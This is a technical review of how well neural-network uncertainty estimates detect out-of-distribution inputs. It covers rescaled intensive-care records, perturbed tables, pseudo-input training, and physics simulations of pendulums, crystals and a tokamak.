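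Ulmer and colleagues explain the anchored ensemble's success in a similar way. They think the random reference weights lead its members to more varied solutions, whose confident regions overlap less. They suspect that Bayes-by-Backprop did well mainly because it had underfitted the data. Its poor mortality predictions fit that explanation, so its result here is little reason to use it.

The same reasoning applies to Bayesian neural networks. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps confidence in binary classification below a limit less than 1, even far from the data. At large distances, the mean and standard deviation of the raw output grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio approaches a constant. If the raw output is Gaussian and its mean equals one standard deviation, about 84% of the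 sampled networks give a positive output, and the average probability stays near 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across networks. But if the mean is six standard deviations, as in the table above, the average probability is practically 1.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) point out in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* that such networks can therefore still be overconfident. They add infinitely many ReLU features, which makes the output variance grow with the cube of the distance instead of its square. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, and the average probability approaches 0.5.

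### A theorem about the limit

Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a general result for ReLU classifiers with any number of classes. One feature of an input grows without limit while the others stay fixed, so each network ends up in a single linear region. The matrix V contains the network's slopes there, with a row for each class and a column for each feature. If no network has a zero in its V, four uncertainty scores converge to fixed values:

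- the maximum probability
- the variance of the probabilities, averaged over classes
- the entropy of the average prediction
- the approximate mutual information

In the proof, the non-zero slopes drive every raw output towards plus or minus infinity. The softmax function, which generalises the sigmoid to several classes, flattens exponentially fast, while the raw outputs change only linearly. The probabilities, and scores calculated from them, therefore stop responding to changes in the input. For a single network, if no two classes have the same slope in the rescaled feature, the probability of one class also tends to 1. This extends a 2019 result by Hein and colleagues, who scaled all the features together.

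The condition on V can fail, for example when the boundary between two predicted classes runs parallel to the axis of the rescaled feature, because moving along such a boundary does not change the prediction. Ulmer and Cinà expect this to be rare, and in one of their two-dimensional examples about 6% of the plotted points had a zero in V. The theorem does not cover categorical features, which cannot grow without limit. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

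Uncertainty can level off at a high value. An ensemble whose standard deviation settles at 0.47 would probably pass an OOD test, because few ordinary records would score that high. The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps growing with distance, but the failure on intensive-care data also required the networks to extrapolate in similar directions. Ulmer and Cinà accept that varied networks could in theory detect OOD inputs, but argue that they often fail to do so reliably. In their plots of a simple dataset, a standard ensemble had large regions of constant uncertainty, and these were less apparent with an anchored ensemble.

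### What a 10,000-fold value stands for

Ulmer and colleagues rescaled measurements to simulate extreme or corrupted values. Small factors correspond to mistakes that could happen in a hospital. A misplaced decimal point gives a factor of 10, and recording the oxygen fraction in inhaled air as 40 instead of 0.40 gives a factor of 100. But a factor of 10,000 would turn a heart rate of 80 beats per minute into 800,000, which a simple range check would reject before it reached the model. Meijerink and colleagues likewise suggest that preprocessing could deal with abnormal values.

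They also question whether high confidence is a mistake in such cases. A model that has learned that risk rises with body temperature would predict an extremely high risk at 100 °C, which they consider reasonable. The question of when uncertainty should rise comes up again in the comparison with measured regret.

The altered records are also internally inconsistent. The test might multiply the maximum heart rate in one period but leave the mean for that period unchanged, whereas a faulty sensor would usually affect many of the 42 heart-rate features together.

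Multiplication can also leave a record looking ordinary, because a standardised value of 0 is the average and stays at 0 whatever the factor. If a researcher multiplies a standardised Gaussian feature by 10, about 24% of patients still have a value within three standard deviations of the mean. Any missing value that the researcher has replaced with the mean does not change. Even a perfect detector would then have an AUROC below 1. Multiplying the raw measurement before standardising it would shift nearly every patient's value.

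### Left-out patients and a second database

Ulmer and colleagues also tested shifts that could occur in practice. They left one group of patients out of training at a time and used it as the OOD set. The groups included newborns, women, men, Black patients, white patients, planned admissions, emergency admissions and patients with particular diagnoses. These records are real, so the values of their 588 features are consistent with one another.

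In MIMIC-III, every model failed to separate these groups, except newborns, from ordinary patients. This includes the autoencoder, probabilistic principal component analysis and the anchored ensemble, which had all succeeded on rescaled features. A good result on rescaled records is therefore weak evidence that a method would detect an unfamiliar kind of patient.

The researchers had compared the groups with the remaining training patients. About 70% of features differed significantly for newborns and 64% for planned admissions, but only newborns were easy to detect. With thousands of patients, even a small difference in averages can be statistically significant. Planned admissions in eICU also overlapped with the other patients in a two-dimensional plot of the data, so many of them may have closely resembled training patients.

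Failing to detect a group matters more when the model predicts poorly for it. For emergency admissions in MIMIC-III, detection was barely better than chance, and the AUROC for mortality prediction was about 0.71 to 0.75 for most models, compared with about 0.85 on ordinary patients. Part of this drop may be due to a smaller training set, since emergency admissions made up 87% of the data. For planned admissions, the mortality AUROC was 0.86 to 0.88 for most models, so high confidence did less harm. For newborns it was between 0.34 and 0.52, so the rise in uncertainty was a useful warning.

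Meijerink and colleagues had obtained a more favourable result for emergency admissions. Their ensembles were more uncertain about this group and less uncertain about planned admissions, in line with how well they predicted outcomes for each. The two studies' uncertainty estimates are not directly comparable, however, because Meijerink and colleagues gave deaths extra weight in training to offset their rarity.

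The last test in *Trust Issues* used one database for training and the other as the OOD set. The two databases hardly overlapped in a two-dimensional plot, and the autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis separated them best. Among the classifiers trained on MIMIC-III, Bayes-by-Backprop and the anchored ensemble did notably better than the rest, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers swapped the databases. Although the classifiers failed to detect the different data source, their mortality predictions remained accurate in both directions, with an AUROC of about 0.87 for most models.

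### Later tests

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) repeated the rescaling test on eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, using 100 features for each factor and three kinds of network. The table gives the AUROC on eICU. The first three rows use the maximum probability from a single network, where a lower probability means more uncertainty.

| Model and score | Factor 10 | Factor 100 | Factor 1,000 |
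|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, maximum probability | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| Residual network, maximum probability | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
| Transformer, maximum probability | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Plain network, distance between activations | 0.685 | 0.828 | 0.892 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.900 |

The results for the plain and residual networks match the earlier finding, but the transformer's AUROC rose as the scaling factor increased. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute this to its attention mechanism, which relates the features of a record to one another. Transformers also normalise their internal values, which probably limits how far the raw output can grow. In a two-dimensional example, the transformer's confidence still increased in some directions away from the data.

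The fourth row comes from the same kind of plain network as the first, but its score is the distance between the network's internal activations for a new patient and those for the training patients. Rescaled features were therefore still detectable from these activations, even though the network's output probabilities gave the opposite signal. The study did not test ensembles, so it is not evidence for or against the earlier results on ensemble spread.

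Real shifts within a database were again harder to detect. When the researchers trained on eICU patients older than 70 and tested on younger ones, no method had an AUROC above 0.52. A split by hospital unit in MIMIC-IV was easier to detect. The transformer's maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.78, and a variational autoencoder had 0.80.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) recommends testing on realistic patient groups and using density estimators, which learn the distribution of the training records, instead of a classifier's uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also criticises using a classifier's uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution inputs. In the 2021 paper's tests on records from an Amsterdam hospital, one density estimator, a normalising flow, detected COVID-19 patients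 with an AUROC above 0.90, while an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis scored above 0.70. Density estimators can therefore detect some plausible shifts, although they failed on most patient groups in *Trust Issues*.

Toure and Stephens repeated the newborn test on MIMIC-III with 44 features. The variance of the predicted probabilities from a five-network ensemble had an AUROC of 0.750, so disagreement between classifiers can rise on a real shift. They also tried dividing the variance for each class by that class's average probability, because variance shrinks as probabilities approach 0. This raised the AUROC only to 0.753 for the ensemble, but from 0.778 to 0.815 for a Bayesian neural network.

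## Perturbed tables and the problem of plausible inputs

Multiplying one measurement by a large factor, as in the intensive-care tests, is a crude way to alter a table. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof, 2025) used five kinds of perturbation that can act on every feature, each with an adjustable strength. These work on almost any table of numbers, but the altered rows often combine values that would never occur together. A rise in uncertainty on such rows is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty would also rise on the unfamiliar inputs a model receives in practice.

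The study used two tables. One describes 45,730 computer-generated protein structures by nine physical and chemical properties, and the task is to predict a distance between 0 and 21 ångströms. The other contains 11,500 one-second recordings of brain activity, with 178 readings each, and the task is to recognise seizures. The researchers standardised every feature and kept 20% of each table for testing.

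### Five perturbations and three models

Here xⱼ is the value of feature j in a row, σⱼ is that feature's standard deviation, and s is the severity, between 0 and 1.

| Perturbation | New value of feature j |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | xⱼ + ε, where ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σs |
| Masking | 0 with probability s, otherwise xⱼ |
| Scaling | (1 + s) · xⱼ |
| Permutation | The value of feature j in another row with probability s, otherwise xⱼ |
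| Outliers | xⱼ + 3σⱼ or xⱼ − 3σⱼ with probability s, otherwise xⱼ |

Masking imitates missing values, and scaling imitates a badly calibrated sensor. Permutation preserves the distribution of each feature but disrupts the relationships between features.

The researchers compared a deep ensemble with two models based on Gaussian processes. A deep Gaussian process (DGP) feeds the outputs of one layer of Gaussian processes into the next and uses random samples to pass uncertainty through the layers. A deep sigma point process (DSPP) replaces the random samples with a few points and weights that it learns during training.

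For the protein data, the researchers measured the mean absolute error and a calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the model's intervals. If 50% intervals contain 40% of outcomes and 90% intervals contain 80%, the calibration error is 0.10. For the seizure data, they measured accuracy and made a similar comparison of confidence with accuracy. The table gives the results before any perturbation.

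| Model | Protein: calibration error | Protein: mean absolute error | Seizures: calibration error | Seizures: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.112 | 5.525 | 0.040 | 97.6% |
| DGP | 0.132 | 3.425 | 0.054 | 91.2% |
| DSPP | 0.026 | 4.016 | 0.035 | 96.9% |

They then trained each model five times and tested it at severities from 0 to 0.8. On the protein data, the ensemble's calibration error stayed near 0.11 at every severity, while the other two models' errors grew. The DSPP still had the lowest calibration error at most severities, and the DGP had the highest. On the seizure data, all three models stayed fairly well calibrated, and the ensemble was the most accurate throughout.

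Van der Lende and colleagues recommend ensembles as a robust baseline. But the ensemble may have been stable on the protein data because it made little use of the inputs, so altering them could not change its results much. If the distances were spread evenly between 0 and 21, always predicting 10.5 would give a mean absolute error of 5.25, slightly better than the ensemble's 5.525. This explanation does not apply to the seizure data, where the ensemble was accurate.

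The study did not measure the predictive standard deviation, so it is not an OOD test in the sense used here. An ensemble whose standard deviation stayed the same at every severity could produce the flat results on the protein data, yet it would fail an OOD test.

To measure calibration, the researchers kept the original outcome for every altered row. This is reasonable only if a perturbation represents a recording error, because such an error doesn't change the protein itself.

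### A distance that takes correlation into account

If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.95, they almost always rise and fall together, so a point near (2, −2) would be extremely unusual. Checking one feature at a time makes (2, −2) look as ordinary as (2, 2), because every coordinate of both points is two standard deviations from its mean.

The Mahalanobis distance takes such relationships into account. If the training inputs have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of an input x from their centre is

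d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For two standardised features with correlation ρ, this becomes

d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

At (2, 2), d² is 0.4/0.0975 = 4.1, so the distance is about 2.0. At (2, −2), d² is 15.6/0.0975 = 160, so the distance is about 12.6.

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the centre in Euclidean distance. The data have a standard deviation of 1.40 along the diagonal where the two features are equal, but only 0.224 across it. Dividing 2.83 by each of these gives the Mahalanobis distances, 2.0 for (2, 2) and 12.6 for (2, −2). If the data are Gaussian, about 13% of them have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 2), and practically none have a larger one than (2, −2).

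The same two features show how much the five perturbations differ at equal severity. The table gives the points' root mean square Mahalanobis distance after alteration, compared with 1.4 before. The distances are calculated assuming that σ is 1 for the noise and that each permuted value comes from a different row.

| Perturbation | Severity 0.2 | Severity 0.4 | Severity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
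| Masking | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Scaling | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Permutation | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Outliers | 6.2 | 8.7 | 12.2 |

Scaling has a small effect because it multiplies both features by the same factor, which preserves their relationship. Masking moves points away from the data at first and then back towards the centre. Replacing one coordinate of (2, 2) with 0 gives a distance of 6.4, but replacing both gives 0, because 0 is the mean of a standardised feature. It would therefore be reasonable for a model's uncertainty to fall between severities 0.4 and 0.8. The figures would differ for the protein and seizure tables, but the 2025 study pooled all five perturbations at each severity, so its summary may mix nearly ordinary rows with very distant ones.

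### Impossible rows

Statisticians met this problem when measuring feature importance. A common method permutes one column and records how much the model's error grows. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that permuting pregnancy status in a table that also records sex would make the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born. Adding noise or outliers to each feature separately can also create impossible combinations.

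LIME explains a single prediction by randomly perturbing the features of its input. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) compared the perturbed rows with the training rows using a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution, and found a significant difference.

Networks may also disagree more about rows with impossible combinations of values. Hooker and Mentch trained networks on 50 simulated datasets and calculated the average prediction for each value of one feature, leaving the other features as they were. These averages varied more between networks when the feature was strongly correlated with another. A deep ensemble might therefore pass an OOD test made from impossible combinations without being more uncertain about a realistic new case.

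The difference in difficulty can be large. In *phepy* (2025), Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues evaluated detectors on simulated aerosol data. The real features depend on one another, so the team created inputs that were certainly OOD by drawing each feature independently from a standard Gaussian. An autoencoder separated these inputs from ordinary test data with an AUROC of about 1. In intensive-care records, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that an autoencoder reached 0.965 when eICU was the training database and MIMIC-IV the OOD set, but no method exceeded 0.611 when the OOD set was an ethnic group left out of the eICU training data.

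An implausible row can still be a useful test. A broken sensor can record a combination of values that no patient could have, and a hospital might want its model to be uncertain about it. Whether a row counts as plausible therefore depends on the purpose of the test. Independent errors in many columns might represent careless data entry, but they don't represent data from a new hospital or an unfamiliar type of protein well.

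The Mahalanobis distance is only a partial check on plausibility, because it treats the data as a single elliptical cloud. Krumbiegel and colleagues show that it fails when the data lie around a wavy circle, where the empty centre has a distance of 0. A large distance also shows only that a combination is rare in the training data, so it cannot distinguish combinations the researcher happened not to collect from impossible ones.

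### Plausible rows that are not unfamiliar

An obvious remedy is to alter rows while preserving the relationships between features. Borgonovo and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Convert each feature to a Gaussian scale, according to the rank of its values.
2. Predict the feature from all the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors between rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

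In their example, which also has a correlation of 0.95, the new points stay within the cloud of original ones. They prove that the new rows have exactly the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula describes the features, meaning that the features are jointly Gaussian after the first step. Such rows are ideal for measuring importance, but they are not OOD, so they cannot serve as the shifted set in an OOD test.

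*TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a prediction model for tables, creates shifts without altering any row. It draws rows from a simulated causal process and then samples some of them more often than others. It measures the strength of the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much two distributions differ. A divergence of 0.1 corresponds to a change in the split between two classes from 50/50 to about 72/28.

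The original process could have produced every row in this shifted set, which limits what an OOD test can achieve. Suppose the same change happens to two recognisable groups of inputs and nothing else changes. A detector that scores every member of the growing group higher has an AUROC of 0.61, counting ties as half, and no detector can do better. A low AUROC on this test would therefore be weak evidence about the quality of a model's uncertainty. Azizmalayeri and colleagues likewise suggest that their poor results on left-out patient groups may be due to a large overlap with ordinary patients.

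Even when rows really are unfamiliar, nobody knows how much the uncertainty should rise. Recorded outcomes help a little. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, for example, fits a line to the squared errors as a function of predicted variance. The ideal line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. But a single outcome gives only one error, not the whole distribution.

### Training on inputs from sparse regions

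Some researchers generate artificial inputs, called pseudo-inputs, to train a network to be uncertain where it has no data. Like the inputs in an OOD test, these should be unfamiliar but still plausible, which makes them difficult to generate.

Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, start from a network that predicts a mean and a distribution for the precision, which is the inverse of the variance. Their method has four steps:

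1. Fit a density model to the training inputs. For tables, they use a mixture of Gaussians.
2. Draw starting points from the data distribution, and move each one repeatedly in the direction that lowers its estimated density.
3. Train the predicted mean on the real data.
4. Train the predicted precision on the real data and the pseudo-inputs together. At the pseudo-inputs, a penalty pulls it towards a prior distribution that the researchers chose in advance.

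The penalty is the KL divergence between the predicted distribution of the precision and the prior, so the pseudo-inputs need no outcomes. Training the mean first prevents the pseudo-inputs from making the mean predictions worse. In a two-dimensional example, pseudo-inputs close to the training data were enough to produce the desired uncertainty farther away.

The second step does not guarantee plausible inputs. In the earlier example with two correlated features, a pseudo-input might start at (1, 0.8). Density falls fastest across the diagonal, so the first feature rises and the second falls. A step to about (1.25, 0.65) covers an ordinary distance of only 0.29 but raises the Mahalanobis distance from 1.1 to 2.1. Further steps lead towards the combinations that the data rule out. The researchers also warn that a poor density model could put pseudo-inputs in uninformative places.

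The researchers tested their method on 24 datasets, including gap splits, and counted how often each method had the best average result. Theirs came first on 21 datasets for the training objective and on 23 for closeness to the prior. But only three variants of the same approach could be compared on these two measures, and the method trains directly on both. It had the best log-likelihood on only 2 datasets, against 11 for Bayes-by-Backprop. The researchers attribute its weaker log-likelihood to its larger uncertainty, which they consider an acceptable trade-off for safer estimates.

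Willette, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty Calibration via Prior Augmented Data*, train a second network to generate the pseudo-inputs. The generator encodes the rows in a batch, averages the encodings of neighbouring rows, and decodes each average into a distribution over new inputs. Its loss has three parts:

- The first is low where the predictor is confident, so the generator looks for possible overconfidence.
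- The second rewards varied inputs, because the generator could otherwise produce nearly the same input every time.
- The third penalises distance from real rows, which keeps the new inputs near the data and in the gaps between them.

The two networks train in alternation. The predictor learns from real data as usual, and at each generated input a penalty pulls its standard deviation towards 1, without moving its mean. The weight of the penalty is

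λ = 1 − exp(−r² / (2ℓ²))

where r is the distance to the nearest real row and ℓ is a chosen length scale. With ℓ = 1, the weight is 0.005 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.86 at a distance of 2. The predictor can therefore stay confident next to real data.

The researchers divided each of eight regression datasets into ten clusters and held out whole clusters for testing. The generated data improved the negative log-likelihood in 21 of 32 comparisons between models with and without it, and the calibration error in 22. The table shows the negative log-likelihood of the deep ensembles, where lower is better.

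| Dataset | Deep ensemble | With generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 10.73 | 3.24 |
| Concrete | 8.34 | 5.13 |
| Housing | 6.83 | 3.61 |
| Power | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Yacht | 2.39 | 3.78 |
| Wine | 2.18 | 1.24 |
| Naval | −0.42 | −2.81 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −1.03 | −0.38 |

The largest gains came where the original ensemble did worst, although the energy result varied greatly between splits. On the robot-arm data, generated inputs made all four kinds of model worse. Forecasts that are wider everywhere could produce this pattern, as with the naval gap splits. The study did not compare standard deviations inside and outside the training clusters, so it does not show directly that uncertainty rises outside them.

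The comparison also favoured the new method, because only its settings were selected for good performance under a shift. Willette and colleagues chose them by holding out half of the training clusters at a time, but chose the other models' settings on a random split. Some of the gain may come from this difference. The search for overconfidence seems to matter little, since removing that part of the generator's loss barely changed the results on most datasets.

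Krumbiegel and colleagues address the overlap between generated inputs and real ones. They point out that a generator applied to a space with no OOD region would still produce inputs labelled OOD. Their remedy gives each generated input a training weight of

w = 1 − f_ID / max(f_ID, f_OOD)

where f_ID is the estimated density of real inputs at that point and f_OOD the density of generated ones. If these are 0.3 and 0.4, the weight is 0.25. Wherever real inputs are at least as dense as generated ones, the weight is 0. On the aerosol data, training with these weights made the detector's confidence scores much better calibrated and slightly lowered its AUROC. The weights still depend on density estimates, which are hard to obtain in tables with many features.

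### Testing on inputs from the training generator

A model trained on pseudo-inputs needs an OOD test with inputs from another source. If the shifted set comes from the same generator, a high AUROC may show only that the training worked, since the network might have learned some peculiarity of the generator. For example, a network trained to be uncertain about rows with masked values could pass a test on other masked rows by raising its standard deviation whenever a feature is exactly 0. Real standardised measurements are almost never exactly 0, so this rule would not help the network detect a new type of protein.

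Detectors of synthetic content have a similar weakness. *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild* (2025) describes detection as fairly manageable when the generator is known, but reports that detectors for images and text are not robust to generators not seen in training.

The circularity can be less obvious. If researchers choose pseudo-inputs that have low density under a Gaussian mixture, a detector based on the same mixture is bound to flag them. Tuning can also introduce circularity. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) uses an artificial OOD set to decide whether a high value of each signal indicates a familiar or an unfamiliar input. It acknowledges that this set may not match the test anomalies, and relies on the test results to justify the choice.

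Segonne et al. and Willette et al. both avoided the most direct form of the problem by testing on real rows. Willette et al. also trained models on New York house sales from 2008 and 2009 and tested them on sales up to 2019. The models trained with generated data had better log-likelihood and calibration on the later sales. This is stronger evidence than a test on generated rows because no generator produced the change in the housing market.

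### More realistic artificial shifts

Recent table generators can imitate real rows closely but still break hard constraints. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) found men recorded as wives and women recorded as husbands in synthetic versions of a census table, although the real table contained neither. Several of the generators had been modified to make predictions fairer between groups, which may have weakened the link between sex and family role.

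*Diffusion-Based Stress Testing of Overload Monitoring for Resilient Emergency Cellular Networks* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, to generate ordinary rows of text message, call and internet traffic. The researchers then multiply the internet traffic by a random factor between 2 and 5, which shifts it by about 3.6 standard deviations. A change of this size is credible for an emergency, but calls and messages stay at their ordinary levels, so the combination may be unrealistic.

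*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) contains 790 tables with meaningful real anomalies, 856 with statistical outliers from real data, and 800 synthetic tables. The three groups are separate, so researchers can check whether a method that does well on synthetic outliers also does well on real ones.

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) altered medical images to look as if they came from another scanner or from a patient of the other sex, then compared the change in each model's performance with the change on real images of that kind. The alterations predicted the direction of the real change in every case for scanners and in 83% of cases for sex. They also predicted its size better than conventional perturbations did. The study measured performance, not uncertainty, but the same comparison would work for an OOD test on tables. A researcher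 could measure the rise in predictive standard deviation on altered rows and on a real shifted group, and keep only the perturbations for which the two agree.

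## A pendulum and a fusion device: shifts with known physics

A physics simulator can produce inputs that are unfamiliar but still possible. A researcher trains a network on simulations from one range of conditions and tests it on another. The shifted inputs follow the same physical laws as the training inputs, so they don't contain the contradictory values common in perturbed tables. The simulator also provides the correct answer for each input, so the researcher can check whether uncertainty rises and whether it rises enough.

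Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, used a simulated pendulum. Their networks inferred g, the acceleration due to gravity, from the pendulum's length L and its period T, the time of one full swing:

g = 4π² L / T²

For example, a pendulum 0.5 m long has a period of 1.40 s where g is 10 m/s². If a researcher changed only the length in this record, to 1.4 m, the correct value of g would become 28 m/s², and the stored answer of 10 would be wrong. A simulator would also lengthen the period, to 2.35 s, so the answer would still be 10.

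### The simulated measurements

Each input consisted of 13 numbers: the pendulum's mass, its largest angle of swing, one measurement of its length L and ten of its period. The 90,000 training examples had gravitational acceleration g between 5 and 15 m/s² and L between 0.2 and 0.8 m. The length measurements had a random error of 2%. The size of the period errors, ν, varied between pendulums.

Caldeira and Nord compared a deep ensemble, a Bayesian neural network fitted by variational inference, and concrete dropout, a form of Monte Carlo dropout that learns each layer's dropout rate during training. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units and predicted a mean and a standard deviation for g. For each input, they took ten predictions from each method and used the spread of these predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

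For the aleatoric part, physics provides a reference value. Standard error propagation calculates how errors in the measurements carry over to g. If one averages the ten periods, the result is approximately

(σ_g / g)² = 0.02² + 4ν² / 10

The factor of 4 appears because the formula for g squares the period, and the 10 appears because averaging ten measurements divides the variance by ten. The relative uncertainty in g is therefore 2.1% when ν is 1%, 3.7% when ν is 5% and 12.8% when ν is 20%.

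Caldeira and Nord trained the networks on three ranges of ν and calculated the correlation between the predicted aleatoric uncertainty and the value from error propagation.

| Period errors in training | Deep ensemble | Concrete dropout | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 1–10% | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| 1–20% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

With the narrowest range, each of the three methods predicted nearly the same relative uncertainty for every pendulum. Caldeira and Nord suggest that a network first learns the average and may never learn the differences if they are small. They warn that such a model can still have a very good calibration curve. They used the widest range for the tests on shifted inputs.

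### Longer pendulums

In one test, L and T increased together while g stayed between 5 and 15. The spreads of the deep ensemble and the Bayesian network rose slowly as L moved away from the training range. Concrete dropout's spread was zero for most inputs, regardless of L.

The dropout rates explain this, because training had reduced them to less than 0.0001 in every layer. With 300 hidden units and a rate of exactly 0.0001, about 74% of inputs would have no units switched off in any of ten passes, so their ten predictions would be identical. Caldeira and Nord consider low epistemic uncertainty reasonable inside the training range, because the task is simple and there are plenty of data. But concrete dropout learns its rates only from those data, and the same rates then apply to inputs outside that range.

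They knew the true g, so they could also check calibration at each length. They measured miscalibration as the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal, which is 0 for perfect calibration and 0.5 at worst. The table shows averages over six runs.

| Method | L from 0.2 to 0.8 m (training range) | L from 0.8 to 1.2 m | L from 1.2 to 1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
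| Concrete dropout | 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Bayesian network | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.067 |

Concrete dropout had the best calibration inside the training range but by far the worst outside it. Anyone choosing a method by its calibration on in-range data would again have picked the one whose uncertainty failed to rise.

These areas are easier to interpret as errors in the standard deviation. If the prediction errors are Gaussian with mean 0, and their standard deviation is k times the stated one, with k at least 1, the area is

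½ − (2/π) arctan(1/k)

By this formula, an area of 0.21 corresponds to errors about twice as large as stated. All three methods were overconfident for the longest pendulums, though the deep ensemble only slightly. Its errors were about 12% larger than stated, and the Bayesian network's were about 24% larger.

### Stronger gravity

The ensemble did much worse when g itself left the training range, rising above 15 m/s² while L stayed between 0.2 and 0.8 m. All the networks predicted values near the top of the training range and never above it, although nothing in their design imposed that limit. The spread of the ensemble and the Bayesian network rose again, but Caldeira and Nord found that the spread severely underestimated the errors.

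Suppose the true g is 20 and every network predicts a value near 15. The error is about 5, whereas measurement noise with ν at 10% would give a standard deviation of only about 1.3. To account for the error, the spread of the networks' predictions would have to be several times the noise, but it can't be that large when all the predictions are near 15.

Each measurement in these inputs can look ordinary on its own. At g = 20, a pendulum 0.5 m long has a period of 0.99 s. That length and that period both occur in the training data, but not together, because pendulums of that length had periods of at least 1.15 s in training, apart from measurement noise.

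An OOD test that only checks whether uncertainty rises would give the ensemble a similar result on both shifts, even though its error bars were nearly right for long pendulums and far too narrow for strong gravity. Caldeira and Nord conclude that deep ensembles and Bayesian networks could flag OOD inputs, but that the size of their epistemic uncertainty is unreliable on those inputs. They still recommend deep ensembles, which did best or close to best in every test.

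### Stretched and compressed crystals

Uncertainty can also stop rising as a shift grows. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the energy of groups of carbon atoms from their positions. The training data covered diamond, graphite and graphene, which is a single layer of graphite. They then stretched and compressed perfect crystals of each material, by up to 10% for diamond and 20% for graphite and graphene. They calculated the true energies with density functional theory, the same quantum-mechanical method that had produced the training data.

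They built ensembles of 100 networks in four ways: by resampling the data, by dropout, by varying the starting weights, and by saving copies of one network during training. With all four methods and all three materials, the spread rose modestly as the crystal left the training range, but more slowly than the error. Farther out, the spread levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. A test could therefore show a clear rise at a moderate shift and a smaller one at a larger shift in the same direction.

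The researchers suspected that the networks' bounded tanh units were responsible. In strongly compressed graphene, the last layer's outputs were close to their limits, which would make the networks insensitive to further compression. But the outputs were also close to their limits near the crystal's normal size, so this cannot be the whole explanation. SchNet, a network of a different design, was also overconfident, and in some cases its spread levelled off too.

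Raising the dropout rate from the original 10% widened the error bars for stretched diamond but didn't change the error or the uncertainty much for compressed diamond. At 80%, the network could no longer learn the energy curve and predicted almost the same energy at every size.

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) estimated the uncertainty of two large pre-trained models on seven datasets of molecules attached to surfaces. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error ranged from below zero to 0.76, depending on the dataset and the method. Some methods had an average miscalibration area above 0.35, compared with at most about 0.1 on data like the training data. If overconfidence was the cause, an area of 0.35 means the errors were about four times as large as predicted.

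### From Alcator C-Mod to SPARC

A tokamak confines hot plasma in a ring using magnetic fields. Plasma with a tall, narrow cross-section tends to drift up or down, and the displacement grows exponentially. At a growth rate of 100 per second, it increases by a factor of about 2.7 every 10 milliseconds. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* trained a network that predicts the growth rate in about 35 milliseconds on one processor core. The physics solver that supplied the correct answers takes about three minutes.

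The study uses 10,162 plasma states from real experiments on Alcator C-Mod and 8,734 scenarios that the researchers simulated for SPARC. They trained the main model on data from both machines, so its results on SPARC do not measure transfer to an unfamiliar machine. Its mean absolute error was 5.4 per second on C-Mod and 12.7 on SPARC.

The rank correlation of 0.73 between ensemble spread and distance from the training data was calculated from both machines' cases together. Some of it may reflect a difference between the machines, because the SPARC cases cover a wider range of conditions. A correlation within each machine would be better evidence that spread increases with distance.

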